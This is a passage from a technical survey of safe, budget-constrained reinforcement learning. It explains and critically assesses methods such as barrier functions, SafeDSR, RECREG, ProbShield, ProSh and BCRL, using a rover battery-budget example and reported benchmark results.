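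Cheng attributes the stall to the size of the problem and the greater variation in total cost. The number of combinations of lanes and actions grows from 9 for one agent to 81 for two and 729 for three, before counting the time step and the cost so far. Splitting the Q-value does not reduce this number. Cheng suggests giving each agent its own share of the risk but does not test this. The evidence comes from one small environment and a method that stores its estimates in tables, so it does not show that three agents are a general limit.

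### The barrier split: ruling actions out

A multiplier puts a finite price on cost, so a large enough reward can always outweigh it. For rules that allow no violations, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, make the price infinite. After each step, the agent receives a damage signal $D$, which is 1 if the step broke the rule and 0 otherwise. The Q-value then splits into

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi_R(s,a) + B^\pi(s,a), \qquad B^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0} \log(1 - D_{t+1})\Big].$$

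Since $\log 1 = 0$ and $\log 0 = -\infty$, the barrier $B$ is 0 if the policy is certain to avoid damage after action $a$, and $-\infty$ if there is any chance of damage. *Assured RL* also proves this. The barrier is therefore a risk function with only two values, safe and unsafe.

The agent can learn the barrier without any information about reward. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), it starts with $B = 0$ everywhere and updates it after each step:

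$$B(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } D = 1, \text{ or if } B = -\infty \text{ for every action in } s',\\ \text{its old value} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If an action causes damage even once in a state, the agent permanently rules it out in that state. The agent also rules out any action that leads to a state where every available action is unsafe.

This update assumes that the agent will next take a safe action if there is one. The two estimates still follow the same next action, as they must, because the agent also excludes unsafe actions from its reward estimate. Suppose the rover drives fast with 1 unit left and overspends. The Q-value for that action becomes $-\infty$, so from then on the rover's estimate for the first stage assumes that it will drive slowly in this situation. The value of driving fast in the first stage then settles at the correct 5 instead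 of 6.

Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps needed to find every unsafe state-action pair is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S|\,|A|}{p_{\min}}\,\log\big(|S|\,|A|+1\big).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and $L$ is the longest delay before an unsafe action can be detected. If the rover met difficult ground in 1% of stages instead of 50%, the bound would be 50 times as high. Finding an almost optimal policy generally takes more data, because the agent has to estimate values precisely instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe.

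The number of damaging steps is limited too. There can be at most one per state-action pair, because each one rules out the pair that caused it. But the proof assumes that the agent can try any action in any state, as in a simulator. The agent also cannot tell when it has found every unsafe pair unless it knows $p_{\min}$ and $L$, or bounds on them.

Castellano and colleagues allow up to $M$ units of damage per run by adding the remaining budget to the state and treating only a drop below zero as damage. This turns a hard budget into a rule that allows no violations. The agent must then learn a separate barrier for each level of the remaining budget, although they mention a way to avoid this.

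They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a square room without touching the walls or an obstacle. After 20,000 training episodes, an agent that already knew the barrier reached the goal safely in all 100 test runs, compared with 49 for ordinary Q-learning. The comparison favors the method, because its agent had learned the barrier from 2 million earlier episodes. That agent also kept further from the obstacle than the ordinary one, possibly because the method divided the room into a grid and ruled out an action for a whole cell if it caused a collision from any position in that cell.

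Like a classical shield, the barrier treats a tiny risk the same as a certainty, so it cannot represent a limit that allows the rover to exceed its budget in 10% of runs. Such a limit requires an estimate of the probability of going over.

### SafeDSR: separating behaviour from costs

When the costs change, an agent with split Q-values has to relearn $Q_C$ from scratch, even if it moves through the world exactly as before. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, try to avoid this relearning. They point to a 2022 driving method by Schmidt and colleagues that learns separate estimates of reward and cost and applies $\lambda$ only when choosing an action. Learning the two estimates separately duplicates work, because each requires learning how the world responds to the agent's actions.

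Their method, SafeDSR (safe deep successor representation), learns this shared part once. A successor representation predicts how often the agent will visit each state in future, much like the occupancy measures in the linear programme for CMDPs. In a large problem, a neural network describes each state and action by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent learns their expected discounted totals:

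$$M^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If the reward and cost of each step are approximately weighted sums of these features, with weights $w_r$ and $w_c$, then

$$Q_R(s,a) \approx w_r \cdot M(s,a), \qquad Q_C(s,a) \approx w_c \cdot M(s,a).$$

Both Q-values use the same $M$, and therefore the same next action. The agent chooses the action with the highest $Q_R - \lambda(Q_C - d)$. Since $\lambda d$ is the same for every action, the budget affects the choice only through $\lambda$.

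For the rover, the features could be the numbers of slow and fast stages. A rover that plans to drive fast and then slowly has one of each. With reward weights of 1 for slow and 3 for fast, and cost weights of 1 and 2, it predicts a reward of 4 and a cost of 3. If the ground gets rougher and a fast stage uses 2.5 units on average, the rover only has to change the cost weight for fast stages to predict the new cost of 3.5.

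Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR on a simulated maze with one, two or three rooms. Each step in a hazardous area used 1 unit of a budget of 5. They trained ten agents with each method and measured the share of training attempts that reached the goal within budget. With one room, SafeDSR reached about 70%, while two methods with PID-controlled multipliers exceeded 80%. SafeDSR was the only method to exceed 60% with two rooms and 30% with three.

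Girstl and colleagues also compared SafeDSR with SafeDQN, which learns a single Q-value for $r - \lambda c$ and explores in the same way. SafeDQN did much worse in two and three rooms, although with more training it became far more successful in two. This suggests that SafeDSR learns faster, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting reward from cost, because SafeDSR also has a different network structure. SafeDSR may also have had an advantage because they tuned it for the task but ran most of the other methods with default settings.

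To test adaptation, the hazardous areas were moved after training. Relearning only the reward and cost weights was enough to shift the agent's routes towards the new safe area. In a harder test, the safe and hazardous areas were swapped, and the agent still found a way through. It generally adapted better if its feature network had already been given random positions from the whole maze, because a trained agent has little experience of places it used to avoid. The results are mostly shown as pictures of routes, because rewards are difficult to compare when a new layout can make the task easier or harder.

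SafeDSR has to relearn $M$ as well if the best policy changes a lot, and it works only with a limited set of actions. Girstl and colleagues also expect difficulty in complex environments, where weighted sums of learned features may not predict rewards and costs well. A battery budget adds another problem if the state includes the remaining charge. If driving fast starts to use more charge, the rover reaches different states than before, so changing the cost weights is not enough.

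## How can a risk budget be enforced while the agent is still learning?

An agent with separate estimates of reward and cost can still exceed its budget while it learns, because a Lagrange multiplier only makes high-cost actions less attractive. Some methods instead check the estimated cost or risk before every step. If the agent's choice would exceed the limit, a backup policy trained only to minimize cost or risk chooses the action. Newer versions give the agent a risk budget, which is the amount of future cost or violation probability it is still allowed, and let the agent decide how to use that budget. How well this works early in training depends on how accurate the estimates are.

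### Handing over to a backup policy

*Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies. A task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy takes over when a violation is likely and guides the agent back to safety. Before the agent starts its task, it learns from recorded data which situations tend to lead to violations, so it has to discover fewer of these situations by accident.

Experiments compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that pursue reward and safety together, using six simulated tasks and a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Recovery RL traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. However, it had no formal safety guarantee.

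*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) adds guarantees to this design. The designer sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the probability of ever breaking a rule. The rule may depend on what happened earlier in the run, as long as a finite automaton (a simple machine that reads events one at a time) can detect when the agent breaks it. For example, one rule for the submarine game Seaquest requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The rule can also be a hard budget in whole units, because the automaton only has to count the units used.

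The agent trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time. Before each step, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the run. If this probability is below a limit $\epsilon_t$ for that step, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

Recovery RL instead estimates the risk of the agent's actual behaviour, including later actions by the task policy. If the task policy is unsafe, even a harmless action can receive a high risk estimate, so the recovery policy takes control more often than it needs to. RECREG avoids this by assuming that the backup policy will take over after the proposed action.

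The two methods also differ in what the task policy learns from an intervention. In Recovery RL, the task policy learns as if its own proposed action had led to whatever happened next, so it may keep proposing unsafe actions. RECREG gives every blocked action a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, no permitted action can have a lower value, so the task policy learns to prefer permitted actions. If a task has negative rewards, the designer would first have to shift them so that none are below zero.

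### Spreading a risk limit over many steps

Small permitted risks can add up, which is a known drawback of assuming the agent will act carefully later. Goodall and Belardinelli's main theorem therefore requires the step limits $\epsilon_t$ to sum to at most $\epsilon$. If the backup policy's own risk from the start is also below $\epsilon$, then according to the theorem the overall risk is at most $\epsilon$, whatever actions the task policy proposes.

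The proof seems to need a stronger condition, because it omits the risk that the backup policy takes before the shield first permits a proposed action. If the backup policy first uses almost all of $\epsilon$, and the task policy then uses all of its step limits, the total risk can approach $2\epsilon$. The rover with a hard budget of 4 units is unaffected, since its backup policy of always driving slowly has no risk.

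The simplest way to choose the step limits is to divide $\epsilon$ equally, but this is usually too cautious. The agent could instead start with the whole limit and reduce it as it takes risks, but it is hard to decide how much to subtract. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the agent's first action cannot cause a violation immediately but creates a 6% risk two steps later. If the shield subtracts 6%, only 4% remains. At the next step the risk still lies ahead, so the shield counts the same 6% again and intervenes because it exceeds the remaining 4%.

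Goodall and Belardinelli therefore subtract only the immediate risk $p_t$, which is the probability of a violation on the current step, and adjust for the fact that the run has survived:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \frac{\epsilon_t - p_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

In this example the immediate risk is zero, so the limit stays at 10% and the later 6% fits within it. The rule also prevents an agent from repeating a risk just because nothing went wrong the first time. If an action has an immediate risk of 10% and the limit is 10%, taking it once reduces the remaining limit to zero.

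This rule can still fail if the same remaining limit applies wherever the run goes next. Suppose an action leads, with equal probability, to a state with an unavoidable 18% risk or to one with no unavoidable risk. The average is 9%, so the shield permits the action under a limit of 10%. But in the second state the agent may still use nearly all of its 10% limit, which would bring the overall risk to almost 14%. The theorem does not cover this case, because step limits that stay near 10% add up to far more than 10%.

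How soon any guarantee begins depends on what the designer knows. RECREG has three versions:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the shield can compute risks exactly and works from the first step of training.
- If they are unknown, the agent can estimate them by counting outcomes. The number of times it must try each action in each state grows with the number of states and with $(H/\epsilon')^2$, where $H$ is how many steps ahead the shield looks and $\epsilon'$ is the acceptable error. Halving the error takes four times as many trials.
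- The agent can also learn the risk directly, without a model. In this case Goodall and Belardinelli prove only that the estimates eventually converge.

In the last two versions, the agent has no reliable protection while it collects its first data. The difference was large in a small Pac-Man game with 8,124 states, where at least 99% of runs had to avoid violations. Reaching the food earns a reward of 1. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

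| Method | Runs without a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG with known probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| RECREG with estimated probabilities | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| RECREG without a model | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 39.6% | 0.989 |

The agent was safe and successful when the probabilities were known, but when they were estimated it was only nearly safe enough and rarely reached the food. The model-free version did meet its limit on several simpler tasks.

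Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a simulator of its environment, and tested it on the full Seaquest game. Under a rule covering oxygen, enemies and surfacing without a diver, the agent earned about 29% more than unshielded DreamerV3, with a slightly lower violation rate. But they used a fixed limit of 1% per step in runs of up to 27,000 steps, so the step limits did not add up to a meaningful limit for the whole run. They acknowledge that setting the step limit freely gives up the formal guarantee.

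### Letting the agent divide its risk among outcomes

A single remaining limit is also wasteful when risk is more useful after some outcomes than others. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) lets the agent divide its limit among the states it might reach next. The method, which *RECREG* calls ProbShield, adds to each state a risk budget $q$, the highest probability of a violation allowed from then on.

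At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and a new risk budget $q(s')$ for every possible next state. Its choice must satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the least achievable probability of a violation from state $s'$. The first condition keeps the average new budget within the current one. The second prevents the agent from assigning a state less risk than it can actually achieve there.

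Suppose the rover may exceed its 4-unit battery budget in at most 10% of runs. It drives fast in the first stage, then sets a risk budget of 0% if it has 3 units left and 20% if it has 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 10%. With 1 unit left, the rover can then drive fast 40% of the time, as the best policy for this limit does, and earn 5.4. RECREG's rule would leave a limit of 10% in both cases, so its shield would block driving fast with 1 unit left, and the rover would earn 5.

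Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent can learn under these conditions stays within the limit. If $\beta$ is exact, the best of these policies also achieves as much reward as any safe policy. Heck and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply because the agent declares its risk in advance.

The shield needs a value of $\beta$ that is never too low. Ordinary value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly from a starting guess of zero risk, approaches the correct value from below, so stopping it early would underestimate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant called interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

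ProbShield, tested with PPO on six simulated tasks, stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all of them. One task has a true resource budget. A media player has to keep its buffer from running empty over 40 steps, but it can download at the fast rate at most 20 times, and it may break this limit in no more than 0.1% of runs. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the safety limits, but neither learned to earn a good reward on every task. ProbShield usually learned a little more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly on tasks where the direct route was dangerous and the agent had to find a detour.

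ProbShield has two practical drawbacks: it needs to know the transition probabilities that affect safety, and the agent has to choose a risk budget for every possible next state as well as an action. Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with the version of RECREG that also knows these probabilities, and RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, including 26.3 compared with 19.0 on a gridworld. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, by an amount that could be due to chance. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower reward to the agent's large set of choices. In theory ProbShield can reach the best policy and RECREG may not, but this is of little use if the agent cannot find that policy.

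### ProSh: a shield for expected cost

ProSh (Hamel-De le Court et al., AAMAS 2026) extends this approach to expected budgets and does not need a model. The state includes an allowance $x$, the expected cost the agent may still incur. At the start of a run, $x$ is the budget $d$, or slightly less if the designer wants a safety margin.

For each possible action $a$, the agent chooses a probability $P_a$ and an allowance $y_a$, which covers the cost of the action and everything after it. A cost critic, called the backup critic, estimates $Q_b(s,a)$, the least achievable expected cost of each action. The backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate, $Q_b(s)$.

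The shield then adjusts the agent's choice as follows:

1. If any $y_a$ is below $Q_b(s,a)$, raise it to that level. The agent cannot claim that an action will cost less than the critic's minimum.
2. Calculate the average claim, $t = \sum_a P_a y_a$.
3. If $t \le x$, leave the agent's choice alone.
4. If $t > x$, switch to the backup action with probability
$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - Q_b(s)}.$$
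5. If $x$ is below even $Q_b(s)$, always take the backup action.

The formula for $\lambda$ lowers the average claim to exactly the allowance, since $(1-\lambda)\,t + \lambda\, Q_b(s) = x$. Unlike a classical shield, ProSh can therefore let an agent take a costly action some of the time.

Once the agent has taken an action and reached a state $s'$, its new allowance $x'$ is given by

$$\gamma x' = y_a - Q_b(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_b(s').$$

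The difference $y_a - Q_b(s,a)$ is the spare allowance, beyond the minimum cost the agent needs. The agent adds this to the minimum cost from its new state to get its new allowance. If by chance it reaches a state where even the backup policy has a high cost, the allowance rises to cover the extra cost. A remaining budget, by contrast, falls by the cost the agent actually incurs. In a deterministic environment, one can subtract the actual cost instead, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that this performs slightly better.

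ProSh also uses split Q-values in an unusual way, with a reward critic that evaluates the shielded policy and a cost critic that evaluates the backup policy. The two estimates therefore assume different next actions. This is acceptable because the agent uses the cost estimate only to set a minimum for each allowance. It would be an error if the agent combined the estimates into a single value by subtracting cost from reward.

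### The shield on the rover

Suppose the rover has an expected budget of 3 units and wants to drive fast in both stages. This uses 4 units on average, so it attaches an allowance of 4 to driving fast. The backup policy drives slowly in both stages and uses 2 units. The shield calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{4-3}{4-2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

so the rover drives fast in the first stage half the time and slowly otherwise.

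If the agent drives fast in the first stage, it expects to use at least 3 units over the whole trip, 2 for the fast stage and 1 for a slow one. This leaves a spare allowance of $4 - 3 = 1$. The second stage needs at least 1 unit, so the agent's allowance for that stage is $1 + 1 = 2$, which is enough to drive fast again. If the agent drives slowly first, it has no spare allowance and must drive slowly again.

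Half of the rover's runs are therefore fast throughout, using 4 units on average and earning a reward of 6. The other half are slow throughout, using 2 units and earning a reward of 2. Across all runs, the rover averages 3 units and a reward of 4, the highest possible for this budget. The shield calculates this mixture directly, which a Lagrange multiplier cannot do.

### The training loop

The shield has to work while its own critic is still learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built ProSh on TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. TD3 trains two copies of each critic and reuses stored experience. The main policy proposes two possible actions at a time, each with an allowance, because two are enough for the best policies in their theory. Training repeats these steps:

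1. Start a run with the budget, minus any safety margin, as the allowance.
2. Let the main policy propose its two actions, then apply the shield.
3. Pick an action at random from the shielded mixture, add a little noise so that the agent explores, and carry it out.
4. Update the allowance and store what happened.
5. Train the backup critic and backup policy to find the lowest cost, and the main critic and main policy to earn the most reward.

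The shield is part of the main policy's neural network during training, so the policy learns from how the shield changes its proposals. If the policy claims too much allowance, the shield adds more of the backup action, which usually lowers the reward. Training therefore favors proposals that fit the budget.

The backup critic needs data on careful behaviour, which ordinary runs may not provide. In every second or third run, depending on the task, the backup policy therefore takes over at a random point and continues to the end. These runs provide direct data on the cost of careful behaviour from many situations. To reduce TD3's tendency to underestimate, the critic's training target also blends the lower of its two estimates with their average.

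### How strong is the guarantee?

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the starting allowance $x_0$ is at least the critic's estimate of the minimum cost, the expected discounted cost of a shielded policy is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\Delta$ is the backup critic's largest error for any state and action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. Each update of the allowance uses two of the critic's estimates, so it can be wrong by up to $2\Delta$. Adding up these errors over all future steps, with discounting, gives the second term.

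This bound applies throughout training, even if the main policy is poor, but it is only useful if the critic is extremely accurate. With an error of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is $0.1/0.01 = 10$, which equals the entire cost limit in four of ProSh's six experiments. Those experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which doubles the term to 20. At that discount factor, the critic's error would have to be below 0.0025 everywhere to keep the term below 1.

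A safety margin cannot make up for an error of 0.05 in these experiments, because the margin would have to be 20, which is more than the entire limit of 10. For a neural network, there is also no practical way to check the largest error over every state and action, including those the agent has never tried.

The rover's shield would fail if the critic were trained only on easy ground. The critic would estimate 1 unit for each fast stage, so an allowance of 2 would appear to cover driving fast in both stages. That is within the budget of 3, so the shield would not intervene, even though the rover would use 4 units on average.

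Exploration weakens the guarantee further. If the agent takes an arbitrary action with probability $\xi$ at each step and the highest cost per step is $c_{\max}$, the bound increases by

$$\frac{\xi\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-(1-\xi)\gamma\big)}.$$

With a cost of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.995 and arbitrary actions 1% of the time, the increase is about 134, while the highest possible discounted cost is 200. This figure is very pessimistic, because in practice an occasional random action rarely leads to the worst possible outcome. The experiments also added small random changes to every action, which is not quite the situation the formula describes.

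The guarantee is weakest at the start of training, when the critic has seen little data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which the critic's error shrinks to zero, such as storing Q-values in a table and exploring enough. They also suggest a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, but leave this for future work. For now, experiments are better evidence than the theorem of how much ProSh exceeds the risk budget while it learns.

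### How ProSh performed

The experiments used six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs per method and about a million steps per run. The speed-limit tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper and the navigation task PointGoal also appear in the CSPO experiments. In the Circle tasks, a robot has to circle an area without crossing the boundaries. The Point robot is easy to steer, while the Car robot must coordinate two wheels.

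Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with PPO-Sauté (PPO with the Sauté RL wrapper), CPO, FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO), and versions of TD3 with either a basic or a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier. The table shows average costs during training.

| Task (cost limit) | ProSh | PPO-Sauté | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (10) | Within the limit throughout | Less reward than ProSh | TD3 with PID did about as well as ProSh; the rest exceeded the limit |
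| Hopper (10) | Within the limit throughout | Within the limit, with the most reward | All exceeded the limit |
| PointCircle (10) | Within the limit after a few steps | Within the limit, with less reward | All exceeded the limit |
| CarCircle (10) | Within the limit after a few steps | Within the limit, with less reward | All exceeded the limit; CPO and FOCOPS earned very slightly more |
| PointGoal (5) | Within the limit on average, but not reliably | Within the limit, with a tiny reward | All exceeded the limit; CPO and FOCOPS earned more |
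| CarGoal (5) | Within the limit on average, but not reliably | Within the limit, with a tiny reward | All exceeded the limit; CPO and FOCOPS earned slightly more |

"Not reliably" means that the cost exceeded the limit once variation between training runs was included. By this stricter standard, PPO-Sauté was safer than ProSh on both Goal tasks and was the only safe method on PointGoal. On Hopper, PPO-Sauté was also safe and earned more reward than ProSh. On the other tasks, ProSh earned more reward than PPO-Sauté and was usually much safer than the remaining methods.

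PPO-Sauté tries to keep every run within budget, while ProSh only has to keep the average within it. The comparison between them is therefore not entirely fair to either method, and some of PPO-Sauté's lost reward comes from its stricter limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are not always directly comparable.

ProSh also used learning rates tuned for each task, while the other methods used default settings. Three training runs are too few to measure rare failures. A million steps is short for CPO and FOCOPS, which cannot reuse old experience as TD3 can; the CSPO experiments trained similar methods for 10 million steps. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that ProSh reduces overspending early in training, but weaker evidence about which method produces the best final policy.

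### When ProSh misses the best policy

ProSh's optimality result applies only to deterministic environments, where each action in a given state always has the same outcome. Even there, an inaccurate critic creates a conflict between safety and reward. To be sure that the best policy is available, the designer may have to set the initial allowance above the budget. The extra allowance grows with the critic's error, and the policy might then exceed the budget by up to twice the extra allowance.

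In a random environment, ProSh can miss the best policy even with a perfect critic, because the spare allowance is the same whichever outcome occurs. Suppose the rover again has a hard limit of 4 units, which it may exceed in at most 10% of runs. ProSh can represent this if the rover's state includes its battery level and overspending has a cost of 1. The rover then starts with an allowance of 0.1 and still has 0.1 after a fast first stage, whether it has 3 units left or 1.

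With 3 units left, the rover cannot overspend, so the allowance is wasted. It earns 5.2 instead of the 5.4 possible under ProbShield, which lets it move the unused allowance to the situation where it is useful. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn a "risk-worthiness" function to guide how it divides the allowance between situations, which would bring ProSh closer to ProbShield without requiring a model.

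The more important limitation for a battery is that ProSh controls only the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget. The rover with an average budget of 3 units meets it exactly, but 37.5% of its runs use more than 3 units, and 12.5% use 6. Defining the cost as the probability of overspending, as in the previous example, addresses this. But the critic then has to estimate the probability of an event that may be rare, and an error of 0.05 would be half of the 10% limit, even before errors add up over the run.

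## What keeps an agent within budget after training?

ProSh's guarantee covers the shielded policy, so it no longer applies if an engineer removes the shield after training. Even a policy that met its limit without a shield may exceed it if the budget or the environment changes. Some methods prepare a policy for these changes in advance, while others check its actions as it runs. Both approaches need an estimate of cost, but errors in that estimate affect them differently.

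### How a safe policy starts to overspend

Sometimes the budget changes after training. A rover trained for an average budget of 4 units always drives fast. If its battery ages and only 3 units are available, the rover will still use 4 unless the budget is part of its state. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes training several policies, some focused on reward and others on cost, and switching between them to suit the current budget.

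The environment can change too. Suppose difficult ground becomes more common, so that a fast stage uses 3 units 80% of the time instead of 50%. A rover that always goes fast would then use 5.2 units on average. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* cites an example of this problem from diabetes control, where agents violated safety limits on simulated patients not included in training.

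Agents that learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, may also face situations the data never covered. Yang, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation*, attribute this to the endless ways the reward-related and cost-related parts of a state can combine. A delivery robot may have data on every kind of hazard and every kind of destination, but not on a particular hazard next to a particular destination.

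Another drawback of recordings of careful operators is that they contain few violations. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that conventional methods need many unsafe examples to learn future costs. An agent that trains online can collect more of these examples, although Yang et al. found that it collects fewer as it becomes safer.

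### Why removing a filter can be dangerous

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. If the filter lowers any speed above 10 to 10, for example, a robot earns the same reward for proposing 15 as for proposing 10, and it may drive at 15 once the filter is gone.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares two ways to train with a filter that moves each unsafe action to a nearby safe one. If the filter is part of the environment, the policy can settle on an unsafe proposal that the filter always corrects to the best safe action. If the filter is part of the policy, training can take the correction into account, but learning can stall when the filter corrects different proposals to the same action. For example, if the filter reduces proposed speeds of 15 and 14 to 10, lowering the proposal from 15 to 14 doesn't change the resulting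 speed, so the policy gets no signal to change.

*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method whose policy should stay safe after the filter is removed. Such a policy has learned the constraint and is simpler to run, but nothing checks its actions in an unfamiliar situation. A run-time filter can catch some mistakes there if its cost estimate is still accurate.

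### Learning what each budget allows

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train a single policy for many budgets using only recorded data. Their method, BCRL, builds on reachability analysis, which finds the states from which an agent can still avoid breaking a rule. Earlier versions mostly handled hard rules. BCRL extends the idea to accumulated cost by making the set of safe actions depend on the budget $\delta$. An action is safe if

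$$Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta,$$

where $Q_C^*$ is the least achievable expected future cost after that action.

The agent also needs a rule for updating the budget. Subtracting the actual cost works in a deterministic environment, but it can fail when costs are random. Suppose the rover has an average budget of 3 units. Driving fast in the first stage is safe, because a fast stage followed by a slow one uses 3 units on average. If the fast stage uses 1 unit, 2 remain, and the rover may drive fast again. If it uses 3, nothing remains, but the rover still needs 1 more unit to finish. The rover uses 3 units on average in the first case and 4 in the second, so its overall average of 3.5 is over budget.

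BCRL's "soft" update avoids this. It is ProSh's update with the action's allowance set to the whole budget, so after a fast first stage the rover has 1 unit for the second, however much the first stage used. The rover then drives slowly, as in a budgeted MDP, and averages exactly 3 units.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy restricted to safe actions meets the expected budget if $Q_C^*$ is exact, but it may leave some of the budget unused. With 2.5 units, the rover can never drive fast, because even one fast stage brings the trip's average to 3. It earns 2, while a policy that drove fast some of the time could earn 3. ProSh can represent such a mixture, but BCRL cannot, because every action BCRL might take has to fit the budget.

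Training has three parts:

1. Learn $Q_C^*$ from the recorded data, ignoring reward.
2. Pair each recorded action with a random budget that is large enough to cover its least future cost, and calculate the next budget.
3. Train an ordinary offline algorithm to maximise reward on the resulting data.

A high-cost action is still a useful example when paired with a large budget, so the method does not have to discard any data. The trained policy takes the state and the budget as inputs. It has no run-time filter and stays safe only because it tends to repeat actions that were within budget in training.

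At every step in the experiments, the agent spreads its remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps and converts the result into a discounted total. With 20 units left for 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the policy receives a budget of about 12.7. Because this calculation subtracts actual costs, the proof for the soft update does not strictly cover the policies that Brahmanage and Kumar tested.

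### How BCRL performed

The main tests used 38 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data, with three cost limits and three training runs per task. BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks. The table gives the average reward for each group of tasks, with cost as a multiple of the limit in brackets. CAPS is the policy-switching method. LSPC learns a model of cautious behaviour, then optimises reward within that behaviour. CDT is a sequence model that takes the desired reward and cost as inputs.

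| Method | Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.38 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.67) | 0.69 (0.81) |
| CAPS | 0.36 (0.76) | 0.57 (0.86) | 0.38 (0.54) |
| LSPC | 0.34 (1.10) | 0.60 (1.01) | 0.74 (1.24) |
| CDT | 0.54 (1.06) | 0.68 (1.04) | 0.42 (0.80) |

In every case where another method earned more reward than BCRL, that method's average cost was over the limit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that sequence models exceed the cost limit partly because they treat it the same way as the reward target. An agent can miss a reward target without harm, but it must stay within the cost limit.

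These are averages, and individual runs varied widely. On PointButton1, BCRL's mean cost was 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs must have been far over it. The results also depend on tuning. On BallRun, raising one setting of the cost critic from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the limit. An engineer with a simulator can find such a problem by testing the policy, but offline methods are meant for cases where testing is difficult.

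Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a ship-navigation policy on about two years of vessel records from the Singapore Strait. The cost was 1 for each step within 555 metres of another vessel. In the most congested scenarios, human captains were this close 30% of the time, while BCRL was this close 26% of the time, with a spread of 3 points between training runs. BCRL reached its destination in 88% of runs. CAPS was this close 23% of the time but reached its destination in 73% of runs. The other ships replayed their recorded routes and could not react, so it is unclear how BCRL would do in real traffic.

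### What to do when the budget is already out of reach

BCRL's training data never pair an action with a budget too small to cover it, so the policy isn't trained to limit the damage once overspending is unavoidable. Zhu, Ying and Wei address this in *Divide and Conquer* with SEVPO, another offline method. They argue that applying the same update in every state makes value estimates inaccurate and, where constraints conflict, leaves the problem with no solution.

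SEVPO first learns a conservative estimate of future cost and uses it to separate safe states from unsafe ones. In safe states, it trains the policy to earn reward within the constraint. In unsafe states, it ignores reward and searches for the lowest-cost way out of them. Suppose the rover has two stages left and only 1 unit of charge. No plan fits the budget, but driving slowly in both stages exceeds it by only 1 unit, while driving fast in both could exceed it by 5.

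Since the split affects how the policy learns, the finished policy should not need a separate filter. But if SEVPO wrongly labels a state as safe, the error is serious, because the policy learns to pursue reward there instead of escaping. The conservative cost estimate makes this error less likely.

Zhu and colleagues report higher performance than earlier offline methods on data of varying quality. They also used only offline data to train a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, for changing environments. This result is encouraging evidence that the method can work outside a benchmark, but a demonstration is a poor way to measure rare failures.

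### Checking an agent that adapts as it goes

An agent can also adapt to new conditions after training without changing its network's parameters. In-context reinforcement learning gives the network a history of the agent's recent runs as an extra input, much as a language agent uses the contents of its prompt. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee) also adapts a pretrained agent without updating its parameters, because changed conditions can drive the agent into unsafe regions.

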